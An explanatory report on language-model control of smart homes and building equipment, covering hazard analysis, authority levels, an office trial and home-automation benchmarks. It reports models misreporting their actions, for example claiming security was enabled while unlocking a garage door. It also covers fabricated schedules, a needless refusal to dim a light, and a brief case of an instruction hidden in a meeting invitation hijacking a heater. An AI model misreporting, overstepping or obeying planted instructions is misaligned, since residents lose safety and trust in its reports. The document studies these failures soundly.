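# Making language-model control of smart buildings and connected devices reliable and safe

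## How a language model operates devices in a building

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. When connected to the software that runs a building's devices, it can turn an ordinary sentence into a command for a heater, a lock or a ventilation fan. Most of this use is in homes. American households owned an average of 21 connected devices in 2025, a figure Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* to explain why people tire of managing them.

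Voice assistants controlled such devices for years before language models arrived, mostly by matching requests against prepared templates. A request such as "Turn on the living room lights at 6 p.m." fits a template. Yu and colleagues point out that the older assistants often failed on "Make the living room bright after sunset" because they had to work out what the speaker wanted. Language models handle such loose phrasing far better, but no programmer has specified in advance what the system will do in response.

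### Where people use it in late 2026

Google is replacing its older Assistant on speakers and smart displays with Gemini for Home, which runs on its Gemini models. In May 2026 Google (2026) opened early access to existing users in 19 countries, excluding business accounts and supervised children's accounts. Gemini for Home was still labelled early access on 25 November, when Keverenge covered that month's update in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (2026). Owners can keep the old Assistant for now, but Google will retire it on home devices on 2 August 2027, as Schenck reported in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (2026). As soon as one person switches, the new assistant becomes available to everyone in the home, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*.

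Amazon's equivalent is Alexa+, which is free to all Prime members according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). Amazon (2026) reports hundreds of millions of users of "the new Alexa experiences", a phrase that isn't specific to Alexa+, and doesn't report how many of them let the assistant control a lock or a thermostat. The newest Echo Dot speaker makes such control easy because it contains a smart home hub that connects to both.

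Home Assistant is an open-source program that owners run on their own hardware with a language model they choose. Its latest release, which *2026.12* (Nijhof, 2026) announced on 2 December, includes a new generation of voice control for users to try. The developers publish how the parts fit together, so outsiders can see how the program works.

Language-model control of heating and cooling plant in large buildings is still mostly a research subject. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* that in most published systems, the model reads sensor data and makes decisions directly. They judged that one alternative, using the model to help train a separate controller (for heating and ventilation, for instance), was relatively underexplored.

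### From a spoken sentence to a moving damper

When someone in a meeting room says "it feels stuffy in here", a microphone picks up the sound and software turns it into text. Home Assistant's *Assist pipelines* divides the exchange into four stages: detecting the wake word, converting speech to text, recognising the intent, and converting the reply to speech. The language model works in the intent stage. If it receives only the text, it cannot use the recording to catch transcription errors.

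Home Assistant's *Anthropic*, a guide to connecting Anthropic's Claude models, explains that the software first compares a sentence with any fixed phrases the owner has set up. If the sentence matches one, it doesn't go to the model. "It feels stuffy in here" is unlikely to match, so it goes to the model.

It does not go alone. The software wraps it in a prompt, the full text the model receives, which also contains instructions and a list of devices with their current states. Hewitt (2026), in *Speaking to the Edge*, a doctoral thesis on a voice assistant that runs entirely inside the home, prints such a prompt in full. Hewitt tells the model that it controls a smart home and supplies the device list in JSON, a plain-text format of names and values. The model is to reply with a JSON block holding only the settings to change, plus a one-sentence explanation, or with an empty block if no device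 is relevant. The largest of the three test homes had 24 devices. In the same style, an invented list for the meeting room might include:

```
"meeting_room_co2_sensor": {"ppm": "1250"},
"meeting_room_ventilation": {"state": "on", "co2_target": "1000"}
```

Carbon dioxide builds up as people breathe, so it is a fair proxy for stale air. Without the sensor entry, the model's only evidence of a problem would be what the speaker said, and with an out-of-date entry, it would reason from old conditions. A model running locally under Home Assistant accepts 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) by default, and the list entry for each device the owner makes available uses some of them.

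A sensible reply would be:

```
"meeting_room_ventilation": {"co2_target": "800"}
```

Requests that name a feeling and no device are hard because several actions, such as opening a window or starting a fan, could be sensible. Hewitt gave 40 requests about mood or atmosphere to Qwen2.5, a mid-sized open model with 14 billion parameters. Hewitt, the only judge, found that every action was relevant in 27 cases and some were in one. In the other 12, the model refused or did something irrelevant. Yu and colleagues describe a related problem with the request "make the bedroom ready for sleep", for which a model may propose lowering blinds that the room does not have. Their system, IoTGPT, therefore fetches the list of connected devices before planning and lets the user review the plan before it runs.

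Home Assistant instead offers the model a set of tools, which are named functions with defined inputs, and the model answers with a tool's name and input values. The software checks those values against the tool's definition, runs the function and returns a result or an error to the model, which can then call another tool or write its closing reply. The check catches a word where a number belongs, but not a valid number that is a bad choice.

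Next, the text command has to reach the devices. In a home, it goes to a hub, the box or program that communicates with the devices. In a large building, it goes to the building automation system, the networked controllers and software that run the building's equipment. Matter is a communication standard that lets home devices from different manufacturers work with the same hubs and apps. BACnet does a similar job in larger buildings by giving each sensor reading, setpoint and switch a standard form that other equipment can read or write.

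The value 800 is a setpoint, the target for a local controller in the ventilation unit. The controller compares the setpoint with the sensor reading and, because the air is too stale, runs a small motor. This motor is the actuator, the part that changes something physical. It opens a damper, a hinged plate in the duct, to let in more outdoor air.

A result then comes back. The hub may report only that it sent the command, or the ventilation unit may report that its target is now 800. Either report can be correct even if a loose linkage kept the damper from moving. The person who complained cares about the air, and the evidence that it has improved is a falling carbon dioxide reading some minutes later.

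### A command, a rule and a loop

In the stuffy room example, the model ran once and issued a single command that changed a device. Someone was present to notice if the change was wrong.

An automation rule is a stored instruction that runs a device action when a time or condition is met, such as "when carbon dioxide passes 1,000, raise the fan speed". The model may write the rule, but ordinary software then runs it, perhaps for years. A mistake in the rule therefore repeats whenever the rule runs, without further involvement from the model, and may first appear at three in the morning or in the first frost. IoTGPT first sorts requests into rules, direct commands, and queries such as "what is the room temperature?", which change nothing.

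Since May 2026, Google has let owners describe a visible event in plain words, such as "Raccoon near trash bin", to use Google's example, and have an automation run when that event appears on camera. The action is fixed, but Gemini has to judge the camera's view each time, so the automation can go wrong if Gemini misreads the image or if the rule was written incorrectly.

In a control loop, the model repeatedly chooses new setpoints, for example every ten minutes, based on the latest temperatures, occupancy and energy prices. Its earlier choices affect the readings it receives later. If it overcools a floor at noon, it receives low temperature readings at 12:10 and may overcorrect. Most tests of home assistants score commands one at a time, so they cannot reveal this behaviour. Hewitt's test, for example, covered only immediate commands.

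### Minutes for the model, seconds for the local controller

Engineers call the choice of setpoints, modes and schedules supervisory control. It usually happens every few minutes or less often, while the local controllers beneath it make corrections within seconds. This division is older than language models and follows from how fast conditions in the building change.

Take a room 15 °C warmer than the air outside when its heating stops. To a first approximation its temperature falls by

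15 × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

degrees after time t, where τ is the time in which the room would lose about 63% of the difference. With an assumed τ of two hours, the room cools by 0.6 °C in five minutes. Nobody is harmed if the next decision takes that long. Air pressure in a duct is different. If several dampers close together while the fan keeps its speed, the pressure climbs within seconds, and something must slow the fan at once.

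Language models are badly suited to that second job because they can take too long to respond. Hewitt's chosen model answered in about 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, but another model in the same comparison averaged four seconds. Yu and colleagues found that one earlier agent, which called its model repeatedly as it planned, took up to 151 seconds on a simple instruction. In that time, the temperature in the cooling room above would change by about 0.3 °C, while a fan controller that corrects every second would miss 151 corrections.

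Leaving the fast loop alone has a further advantage, because a thermostat can keep using its last setpoint when the model or the internet connection fails. However, it will also keep using a mistaken setpoint, such as 30 °C for a nursery.

### Why the same words can bring different actions

A language model produces its reply one token at a time. For each position it computes a score z for every possible token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

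p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. T is a setting called temperature, which is unrelated to heat. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "ventilation" with a score of 2.0 and "window" with 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "ventilation" 62% of the time and "window" 38%. At 0.1, it picks "ventilation" more than 99% of the time. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead.

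That should make the output repeatable, and on a single machine with unchanging software it often does. Output from hosted services varies more. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a provider that processes many customers' requests together may change the order from one moment to the next. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits is enough to change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output then builds on that choice.

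When the same spoken request produces different results on different days, the cause is usually a change in the prompt or the model. The prompt includes the states of the building's devices, so it may differ between Monday and Tuesday even if the request is identical. Google moved Gemini for Home to a newer model, Gemini 3.1, in May 2026, and Home Assistant users must choose a replacement whenever Anthropic retires the model they rely on. A request that worked for months then goes to a model nobody has tried it on.

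Yu and colleagues count this variability among the main obstacles to reliable control, and they address it by storing device commands that have already worked and reusing them. Lowering the model's sampling temperature helps less than might be expected. Hewitt tried four settings from 0.1 to 1.0, and the share of fully correct replies stayed between 88.7% and 89.8%. But each command ran only once at each setting, so these figures measure accuracy and not repeatability, since two runs can both score 89% and fail on different commands. Repeatability doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

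### A fluent reply is no evidence of a correct action

Hewitt also compared what the model told the user with what it told the devices to do. Of 390 replies, 12 did not match the device update. In one, the model switched on the security camera and locked the front door but set the garage door to unlocked, and explained, "Enabled security measures to guard the home." When asked to go back two television channels, it set the channel to "-2" and told the user the change was done.

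A rate of 3% from a model small enough for a home computer is weak evidence about the much stronger models behind Google's and Amazon's products, but the reason for the mismatch is more likely to apply to them. In Hewitt's design, the model writes the command and the explanation in one reply, before any device has acted, so the explanation can only be a prediction, even if it sounds like a report. Home Assistant's design is better on this point because the model receives each tool's result before it writes its final message. Even so, the project's troubleshooting guide has an entry for a model that "said it would do an action to control a device but didn't do it", which can happen when the owner has set the limit on reply length too low. Commercial assistants can also wrongly say that a device is inactive. Google's November update fixed a fault in which Gemini insisted that nothing was playing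 when asked to stop the music.

### Reliability, safety, security and assurance

People use these words loosely, but an electric heating element in a ventilation duct shows how they differ. The element warms the meeting room when air flows over it, but if the fan stops while the element is on, it overheats and can start a fire.

Reliability is how consistently the system does what its users ask under stated conditions, such as having the room warm by eight on 99 working mornings out of 100. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people or property, which here requires that the heating element never heats without airflow, whatever command arrives. A system that carries out every request, including one to heat while the fan is off, is reliable but dangerous, while one that misinterprets half its requests and leaves the room cold may still be quite safe.

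Security means preventing people who have no right to command the devices from controlling them. Suppose the model reads meeting invitations to learn when the room will be in use, and one contains an outsider's hidden instruction to run the heater all weekend. If the heater runs, security has failed, even if the fan also ran and nothing burned. Wei and colleagues also treat safety and security as separate criteria when they compare systems for connected devices.

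Assurance is the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence in the other properties. For the heater, it would include the record of those hundred mornings and a test in which someone stops the fan and confirms that the element loses power. The heater may be safe without this evidence, but an insurer or a new facilities manager would have no good reason to believe it.

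## Deciding what the model may control

Anyone building such a system must first decide which devices the model may operate and how freely. The usual method is a hazard analysis, which lists the ways each device could cause harm. It starts from the device because a mistake can cause the same harm whoever makes it. For example, a burglar can walk through an unlocked door whether a language model misread a request or a resident pressed the wrong button.

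For each device, the analyst writes down five kinds of wrong action. The system may do something it shouldn't, fail to do something it should, act too early, act too late, or carry on too long. The list is close to one in System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. Four devices give an idea of the range:

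| Device | Wrongly done | Not done | Too early | Too late | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room thermostat | Sets a nursery to 30 °C | Leaves the heating off in a frost | Heats an empty room | Warms the room after people have arrived | Holds the night setting through a cold day |
| Front-door lock | Unlocks for a stranger | Leaves the door unlocked at night | Locks while a child is still outside | Keeps an ambulance crew waiting | Stays unlocked after a delivery |
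| Water heater | Raises the tank to a dangerous temperature | Leaves the tank lukewarm for days | Heats hours before anyone needs it | Heats after the morning showers | Keeps heating past the target |
| Smoke extraction fan | Draws smoke towards people | Stays off in a fire | Starts before its dampers open | Starts after smoke has filled the stairs | Runs on when firefighters want it off |

The analyst notes the harm beside each entry, whether anyone can undo it, and how soon it would occur. The time available limits which protections could work. A caretaker who answers the phone within ten minutes can deal with a cold office, but would be too late to protect someone standing under scalding water.

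### Harm, and the time before it

Most thermostat mistakes cause discomfort that someone can reverse by turning a dial. The serious ones depend on who is in the room and how fast it cools. Rearranging the cooling formula from the previous section gives the time a room takes to fall from its starting temperature T₀ to the lowest acceptable temperature T_min when the heating is off:

t = τ × ln((T₀ − T_out) / (T_min − T_out))

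Suppose a frail person's bedroom starts at 20 °C, the air outside is at 0 °C, and the family has chosen 16 °C as the lower limit. Without heating, the room reaches that limit after 0.22τ, which is 27 minutes in a leaky room with a τ of two hours and almost nine hours in a well-insulated one with a τ of 40 hours. If the model wrongly turns off the heating at 11 p.m., the leaky room passes the limit before midnight, while the well-insulated room stays above it until almost 8 a.m., when the occupant will probably be awake.

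Locking and unlocking a door need different rules, even though the same motor does both. Unlocking a door by mistake can lead to theft or assault within a minute, and neither can be undone. Locking it by mistake does less harm, provided that people inside can still open it by hand when the power is out and residents have another way in.

A water heater can be dangerous when set too hot or too cold. Water at 60 °C can scald an adult in about five seconds. Installers often set tanks that hot anyway, because *Legionella* bacteria multiply in lukewarm water, and they fit a valve that mixes in cold water before the tap. Lowering the tank temperature is an obvious way for a model to follow an instruction to save energy. The resulting lung infection might appear weeks later, with no earlier complaint from a user to give warning. A heating element that doesn't switch off can also burst a sealed tank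 if its cut-out and relief valve fail.

A smoke extraction fan clears smoke from corridors or stairs so people can get out. If it fails, they may die within minutes. The right action depends on where the fire is, since a fan that helps on one floor may pull smoke through another. The fan runs so rarely that a wrong setting could go unnoticed for years.

### Four levels of authority

Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, a review of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, define four authority levels:

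- **Advice.** The model recommends something, and a person decides and acts.
- **Human-reviewed output.** The model produces something ready to use, such as code or a set of parameters, and a person checks it before it runs.
- **Autonomous low-risk action.** The model's commands take effect immediately, but only where little is at stake, as with comfort setpoints.
- **Autonomous high-risk action.** The model's commands take effect immediately on functions that bear directly on safety. The review's examples include equipment sequencing, emergency ventilation and emergency boiler shutdown.

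The two autonomous levels give the model the same freedom and differ only in the stakes, so determining which one a system has reached requires a hazard analysis. For example, a bedroom setpoint is not low-risk in the leaky room described above, even though it seems to affect only comfort.

For an ordinary home or office, the four devices might receive these levels:

| Action | Can anyone undo the harm? | Time before serious harm | Level |
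|---|---|---|---|
| Set a room between 18 and 24 °C | Yes | Hours, if ever | Autonomous low-risk |
| Set a room outside that range | Not always | Half an hour to a day | Human-reviewed |
| Lock the front door | Usually | Minutes to hours | Autonomous low-risk |
| Unlock the front door | No | Under a minute | Human-reviewed |
| Choose when the water tank heats, with one full heating a day | Yes | Days | Autonomous low-risk |
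| Change the tank's target temperature | No | Seconds for scalds, weeks for infection | Advice |
| Run or stop the smoke extraction fan | No | Minutes | No control; advice on maintenance only |

A care home would need a stricter table. Locking a door there could trap a confused resident, and 18 °C may be too cold.

Human review protects people only if the reviewer sees the actual command. When the system asks a resident to approve unlocking a door, the phone should show text taken from the command itself, such as "unlock front door", because Hewitt found that the model's description sometimes didn't match its command.

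None of these actions reaches the autonomous high-risk level. Neubauer and colleagues found no study that had given a model that authority either.

### How ready the research is

Neubauer and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for peer-reviewed work published from 2023 to March 2026. They screened 142 records and kept 66 studies. Almost half (32) were about building energy modelling, in which engineers simulate a building on a computer, and only 15 were mainly about control.

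They judged none of the 66 ready for routine use, which would have required sustained or repeated operation in real buildings under human oversight. They rated three as near-term, meaning the idea had worked in its intended role but still needed further work, such as more field testing. They rated the other 63 as research-only.

Four studies reached pilot level, meaning a short deployment in a real building with measured results. Two of them describe the same office trial, so there were three deployments. The two office studies were near-term, and the other two pilots were still research-only. The third near-term study presents a tool for extracting information from building documents. It was tested on records from 13 real buildings but doesn't control anything, so the near-term evidence for control comes from one office. Of the 15 control studies, 12 were done entirely in simulation.

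These ratings have weaknesses, most of which the reviewers acknowledge. One person assigned every label, with no second rater. Members of the review team also co-wrote two of the studies, including the document tool rated near-term. The review excluded preprints, so it missed the fastest-moving work. It mostly covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so it is a poor guide to what a late-2026 model can do. A stronger model would not by itself change the count of zero, though, because that also requires a published record of a system running for a long time in a real building.

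The review also describes six recurring failure modes:

- **Brittle reasoning.** One fault-diagnosis model named faults almost perfectly but could give the wrong cause, and another system's recommendations changed from run to run.
- **Errors in generated logic.** Code runs without complaint but uses the wrong time lag or mistakes one sensor for another.
- **Building models that run but are wrong.** A simulation finishes and gives believable results from incorrect floor areas or heating schedules.
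- **Unfaithful explanations.** The text is persuasive and misstates why the controller acted.
- **Delay.** The model answers too slowly for fast control loops.
- **Dependence on proprietary models.** A provider can change a model without notice, which prevents others from reproducing a result, and some owners may not send building data to an outside company.

Brittle reasoning, faulty code and simulations, and unfaithful explanations all produce output that looks right. This limits human review, because a reviewer who lacks the time or knowledge to find the error will approve it.

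Neubauer and colleagues therefore set out a minimum package for any use of a language model in this field, including purely advisory ones:

- The model draws on trusted documents, data or logs from the building.
- A qualified person reviews any output that bears on safety before it takes effect.
- Fixed safety limits sit outside the model.
- A fallback controller or operator override works without the model.
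- The system logs prompts, retrieved sources, outputs and overrides.
- The builder tests the system on its intended task with real building data before deployment.

The package is sensible, but meeting its requirements doesn't show that a particular system is safe. For example, a fixed limit of 30 °C would satisfy the third item but still be too high for the nursery.

### The Yokohama office trial

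Two of the three near-term ratings are based on a 322 m² office in Yokohama, Japan, where an average of 18.6 people worked. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to choose settings for the office's seven heating and cooling units every two hours during the working day. The model received sensor readings, the outside temperature, an estimate of each unit's power use, records of its earlier choices, and workers' votes on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). In a second version, it also received a description of a map showing where people sat and which areas were warm.

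GPT-4 was too inconsistent to use directly. In an early exercise, only about 30% of its answers ranked the rooms' needs in a consistent order. The researchers therefore limited its answers to a range such as 18–26 °C, ran each request ten times and took the most common answer. Human operators then checked the settings, and people entered them by hand.

The results were striking:

| Method | Electricity per day | Discomfort score |
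|---|---|---|
| Fixed 23 °C, automatic mode | 82.40 kWh | 1.180 |
| Model without the map | 42.92 kWh | 0.869 |
| Model with the map | 53.58 kWh | 0.874 |

Without the map, electricity use was 47.9% lower on days when the model was in control than on the baseline days, and the discomfort score was 26.4% lower. The review gives the trial's length as about 7.5 weeks, but that includes a gap in the middle. The two periods, 15 January to 9 February and 26 February to 8 March, add up to about five and a half weeks.

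Weather is an obvious suspect in a winter trial, so Sawada and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a day's consumption from the outside temperature, the number of people and the control method:

kWh = 130.3 − 6.35 × outside temperature + 0.72 × people − 49.5 (if the model ran without the map)

The last term is the estimated saving after allowing for weather and occupancy. At 49.5 kWh a day, it is larger than the raw difference of 39.5 kWh. If occupancy was similar, the published averages and coefficients imply that the outside temperature averaged about 9.7 °C on the baseline days and about 8.1 °C on the model's days, so the raw difference understates the saving.

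The baseline is a bigger problem. The formula's error margins imply about 29 days of data, and the average consumption then implies that only about five were baseline days. Sawada and colleagues took their consumption figures from monthly electricity bills and did not explain how they got daily values. The baseline was also easy to beat because it held every unit at 23 °C. Late on 7 March, the model switched off four units and set the other three to 20 °C. A cheap timer could have done much the same, but the trial didn't include one.

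Ordinary sensors and rules have achieved similar savings without a language model. *A longitudinal field study of sensor-driven occupancy-centric HVAC controls* covers 13 months in an office in the southern United States, where controls driven by occupancy sensors cut energy use by 43% on workdays and 55% on weekends and holidays without making people less comfortable. The climates and baselines differ too much to rank the two systems.

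The comfort result is also incomplete, because the discomfort score counts only areas that sent votes. Without the map, the model sometimes turned off the heating in an occupied area because no one there had voted, and any discomfort this caused did not affect the score. With the map, the model kept such areas heated, which may be one reason it used more electricity.

The human checks matter most in deciding how much authority to give the model. The paper describes the AI as choosing settings "autonomously", but the trial tested output that operators had reviewed. The paper doesn't report how often they rejected or changed a setting. Anyone considering removing the operators would need that number, because it would show how much of the good result depended on them.

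### Approving each setting or limiting all of them

Neubauer and colleagues conclude that, given current evidence, the model should only advise, leaving decisions to a physics-based controller or a person. Some researchers who build controllers are more confident. *ThermoLLM* (2026) calls control by language models "already highly feasible", citing the Yokohama trial among its evidence.

The practical case for direct control is stronger than that citation. Liang et al. (2025) point out that relying on people to adjust their heating and cooling by hand can make savings inconsistent and disrupt their routines. The Yokohama room needed up to 35 settings a day, for seven units in five rounds. A hundred such rooms would need up to 3,500, and anyone asked to approve that many would soon stop reading them.

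Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) had five models schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger around electricity prices that changed every half hour, with no person approving the schedules. Over seven days, the models achieved 96.7–98.0% of the extra savings that the best possible schedule, found by an optimisation program, offered over a simple off-peak timer. In harder tests, where the user's requirements conflicted, models made serious errors, including fabricating schedules. Some explained a deadline correctly and then committed a schedule that broke it. Jonah and colleagues support direct scheduling only if a separate program with fixed rules checks every schedule before a device acts.

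Both camps agree that unchecked output should not reach a device, but they disagree about whether the check has to involve a person or a physics-based controller. That should depend on whether a fixed rule can separate good commands from bad ones. A rule can keep a room between 18 and 24 °C all year, so a person's approval of each change adds little. A resident should still decide whether the man at the door is the plumber the family is expecting, because no simple rule can determine that.

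An owner can reasonably let the model directly control slow, reversible actions within fixed limits. This conclusion comes from the hazard analysis rather than from a long record in occupied buildings, so a careful owner would treat the first heating season as a trial.

### Safety devices the model must not be able to change

Fire alarms, gas shut-offs and high-temperature cut-outs are meant to work when ordinary control has failed. In a water heater, the thermostat normally turns off the element at the target temperature. If the thermostat sticks, the cut-out, a separate switch with its own temperature sensor, disconnects the power. A gas shut-off closes the supply when its own detector senses a leak or the loss of a burner's flame.

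The value of safety cut-outs depends on their failing for different reasons from the controls they back up. Suppose a water heater's ordinary control fails to stop heating once in ten years, and the cut-out fails one time in a thousand when it is needed. If the failures are independent, the tank overheats unchecked about once in 10,000 years. If the language model can change both the setpoint and the cut-out's limit, one bad output can defeat both, and the interval could shrink towards ten years. Adding a second model to supervise the first wouldn't restore the original figure if both read the same misleading prompt.

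Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, tested how language models choose in a fire. They described a burning building and asked each of five models, 100 times with the same prompt, which of four directions to take. In the easy version, every model chose the exit every time. The hard version added that the user had important thesis materials elsewhere in the building:

| Model | Chose the exit in the hard version |
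|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% |
| Llama-3-8b | 46% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash directed the user to the documents in 32 runs. In another run, it chose a server room, which appeared among the possible answers but not in the scenario.

These results show that one irrelevant detail can change a model's answer to a life-or-death question. A smoke alarm compares a sensor reading with a threshold, so nothing a resident says about a thesis can change its result. The percentages do not estimate how often a current assistant would fail in a real fire, because they come from one written multiple-choice question about an imaginary fire, and all five models are now old.

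For a model that succeeds in all 100 runs, Han and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 96.4% to 100%, so a model with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of more than 3% on that prompt. *Safety Not Found (404)*, an earlier version of their paper (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2025), argues that even 99% accuracy is misleading when a single error can be catastrophic. Owners also can't assume that an upgrade will help, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse than the older 2.0 Flash. A model that its provider replaces every few months is not a fixed design like the fire alarms that inspectors certify.

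The model can still be useful around these devices if it only receives information from them. It may read the fire panel's status, tell a caretaker which detector has gone off or point out that a test is overdue. It must have no way to silence, reset or delay an alarm, or to reopen a gas valve. The fire panel and the firefighters' switch should control the smoke extraction fan and override any command from the building automation system.

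Even if these devices are left off the model's list of tools, the model may still affect them indirectly. A smart switch that the model uses to turn off the kitchen lights may also power the gas detector, and an energy-saving rule may shut down the network box that carries the alarm signal to the caretaker. Before the model gets control of any switch, an electrician should trace what else loses power or its connection when that switch turns off.

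## Testing the model before connecting it to devices

A hazard analysis identifies the mistakes that would matter, and testing shows how often a particular model makes them. The tester should use the same model version, instructions, device list and tools as the finished system. At first, a simulator can replace the devices so that a wrong command doesn't unlock a real door.

Several published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, let anyone compare models on the same work. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise instructions that a home cannot carry out. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home whose temperature, humidity, light and air quality change over time, with devices that follow the Matter standard. *SMH-Bench* (2026), created by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and four universities, includes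 much larger homes. A good score on these benchmarks doesn't make a model safe in a particular building, but their tasks are a useful starting point for an owner's own test.

### Building the test set

A test set for a home should contain at least six kinds of request. The examples here are based on tasks in SimuHome and *SMH-Bench*:

| Kind of request | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command | Set the kitchen water heater to 45 °C | That target changes and nothing else does |
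| Vague complaint | "The dining room feels like a steamer" | The room becomes cooler or drier, or the model asks what to do |
| Impossible request | Cool a room whose air conditioner is already at full power | The model explains the problem and changes nothing |
| Missing device | Turn on a humidifier that the living room doesn't have | The model says so and leaves other rooms' humidifiers alone |
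| Schedule | Turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes | The lights stay on until then and go off at the right time |
| Large home | Put the two fastest fans into sleep mode | Only those two change, out of 135 devices |

The test set needs many possible requests as well as many impossible ones, because a model that refuses everything would get every impossible request right. In HomeBench, GPT-4o correctly rejected 79% of invalid instructions for a single device but carried out only 47% of valid ones. In one case, it refused to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off.

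Some requests are impossible because of their timing. Seo and colleagues include a test case in which a user wrongly believes it is 6 p.m. and asks for the kitchen light to come on "five minutes later at 6:05 p.m." The model should point out the mistake and schedule nothing until the user chooses a time. Other requests set a deadline that a washing machine cannot meet.

Large homes are harder for a model to control because they contain many similar devices. In *SMH-Bench*, the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 85.6% of tasks in the smallest homes but 57.7% in the home with 135 devices. On commands that involved several devices or conditions, its score fell from 80.8% to 14.0%. An owner should therefore test with the building's real device list, including any confusing names.

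Shortening the list can make matters worse. Li and colleagues used a search to give a model only the rooms that seemed relevant to each request. The search returned no useful information about the device's state for about three-quarters of single-device instructions.

The owner should also add requests for every serious action in the hazard analysis, along with similar requests that should not trigger it. For unlocking a front door, the set might include "let the plumber in", as well as "is the door unlocked?" and "unlock my phone", which should not unlock it.

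### Checking what changed in the home

HomeBench compares the model's command with an expected command instead of running it. This is quick, but it can mark a command wrong because of a harmless difference. About a third of GPT-4o's errors involved the format of the answer, and in one example the only fault was a pair of quotation marks around the name of a fan setting. Comparing commands can also penalise a model that reaches the right result with different commands.

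It is better to run the command in a simulator and compare the home before and after. Let S₀(a) be the value of a setting a before the request and S₁(a) its value afterwards. If G is the set of settings that should change and g(a) is the correct new value, the model passes when:

S₁(a) = g(a) for every setting in G

S₁(a) = S₀(a) for every other setting the model could have changed

Suppose someone asks the model to turn off a bedroom lamp, and it also unlocks the front door. A test that checks only the lamp would pass it. *SMH-Bench* fails a model that changes an unrelated device. *SimuHome* compares the goal with the final state of the relevant devices, so it could miss an extra change elsewhere.

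Timers and existing rules may also change settings during a test. To distinguish these changes from the model's, the tester can run the simulated home twice from the same starting point, once with the model and once without it, and compare the results.

A test that checks only the final state can miss problems along the way. If the model unlocks the door and relocks it a minute later, the door ends in the correct state, but a burglar may already be inside. The test therefore also needs conditions that must hold throughout. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives ten conditions that a program can check in a simulated home, including that the heater and air conditioner never run together.

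A model's score also depends on when the simulator checks the result. Seo and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 sometimes faded lights over two or three seconds, but the simulator checked the brightness immediately. Allowing three more seconds before the check raised the model's score on vague complaints from 44% to 62%.

When a request is impossible, the model's explanation also has to be right. Both simulators use another language model to judge replies. In a sample of 200 *SMH-Bench* tasks, that model's judgements matched those of human experts 98% of the time. The tester should still check what happened to the devices, because a model can recognise a problem and act anyway. When a user asked GPT-4.1 to warm a kitchen that had no heat pump, it operated the one in the living room.

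### Scores on the three benchmarks

HomeBench contains more than 170,000 instructions for 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. The prompt lists the devices with their current states and permitted values. It tells the model to answer "error_input" if a device or function doesn't exist, as the sample prompt in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) shows. In a mixed instruction, the model must carry out the valid parts and report the others. These are success rates from 2025:

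| Instruction | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, four examples | o3-mini, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 46.7% | 74.3% | 83.8% |
| Invalid, one device | 79.1% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Valid, several devices | 13.9% | 45.7% | 57.5% |
| Invalid, several devices | 0.0% | 61.9% | 64.0% |
| Mixed, several devices | 2.1% | 23.4% | 38.5% |

Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from zero to 62% on instructions in which every part was invalid, so the zero was partly a result of the original prompt. The zero was also based on only 97 of the more than 17,000 test instructions.

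SimuHome has 600 episodes, each a single request in a prepared home. They are divided equally among 12 categories. In an early version of the study, GPT-4.1 led with an average of 54%. The final version, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, covers 18 models and includes GPT-5.1, whose category scores average about 77%:

| Request | GPT-4.1, possible / impossible | GPT-5.1, possible / impossible |
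|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | 98% / 82% | 100% / 94% |
| Vague complaint | 44% / 44% | 80% / 50% |
| Explicit command | 84% / 88% | 86% / 92% |
| Action at a set time | 50% / 12% | 60% / 100% |
| Action linked to an appliance finishing | 46% / 34% | 72% / 92% |
| Coordination of two appliances | 34% / 32% | 56% / 44% |

Each percentage comes from 50 episodes, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Even so, scheduling is clearly harder than direct control.

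Seo and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to missing feedback. When a direct command is invalid, the model receives an error message and can try again, which happened in more than 40% of successful explicit-command episodes. When the model stores a schedule, the system confirms only that the schedule was saved. A wrong command inside the schedule causes no error until it runs, and even then the simulator doesn't notify the model.

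*SMH-Bench* (June 2026) has 1,100 tasks. When models had to look up device states with tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score, 85.2%. It scored 94.0% on simple commands but 64.0% on automation scheduling, which made up 14% of the tasks and about a third of its failures. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, scored higher on scheduling (69.3%) despite a lower average (77.8%). For an owner who mainly wants schedules, the scheduling score is therefore more useful than the average.

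### Results from late 2026

The scores on those three benchmarks predate the models released in the second half of 2026. Newer studies also give models pictures and sound, so their scores are not directly comparable with these.

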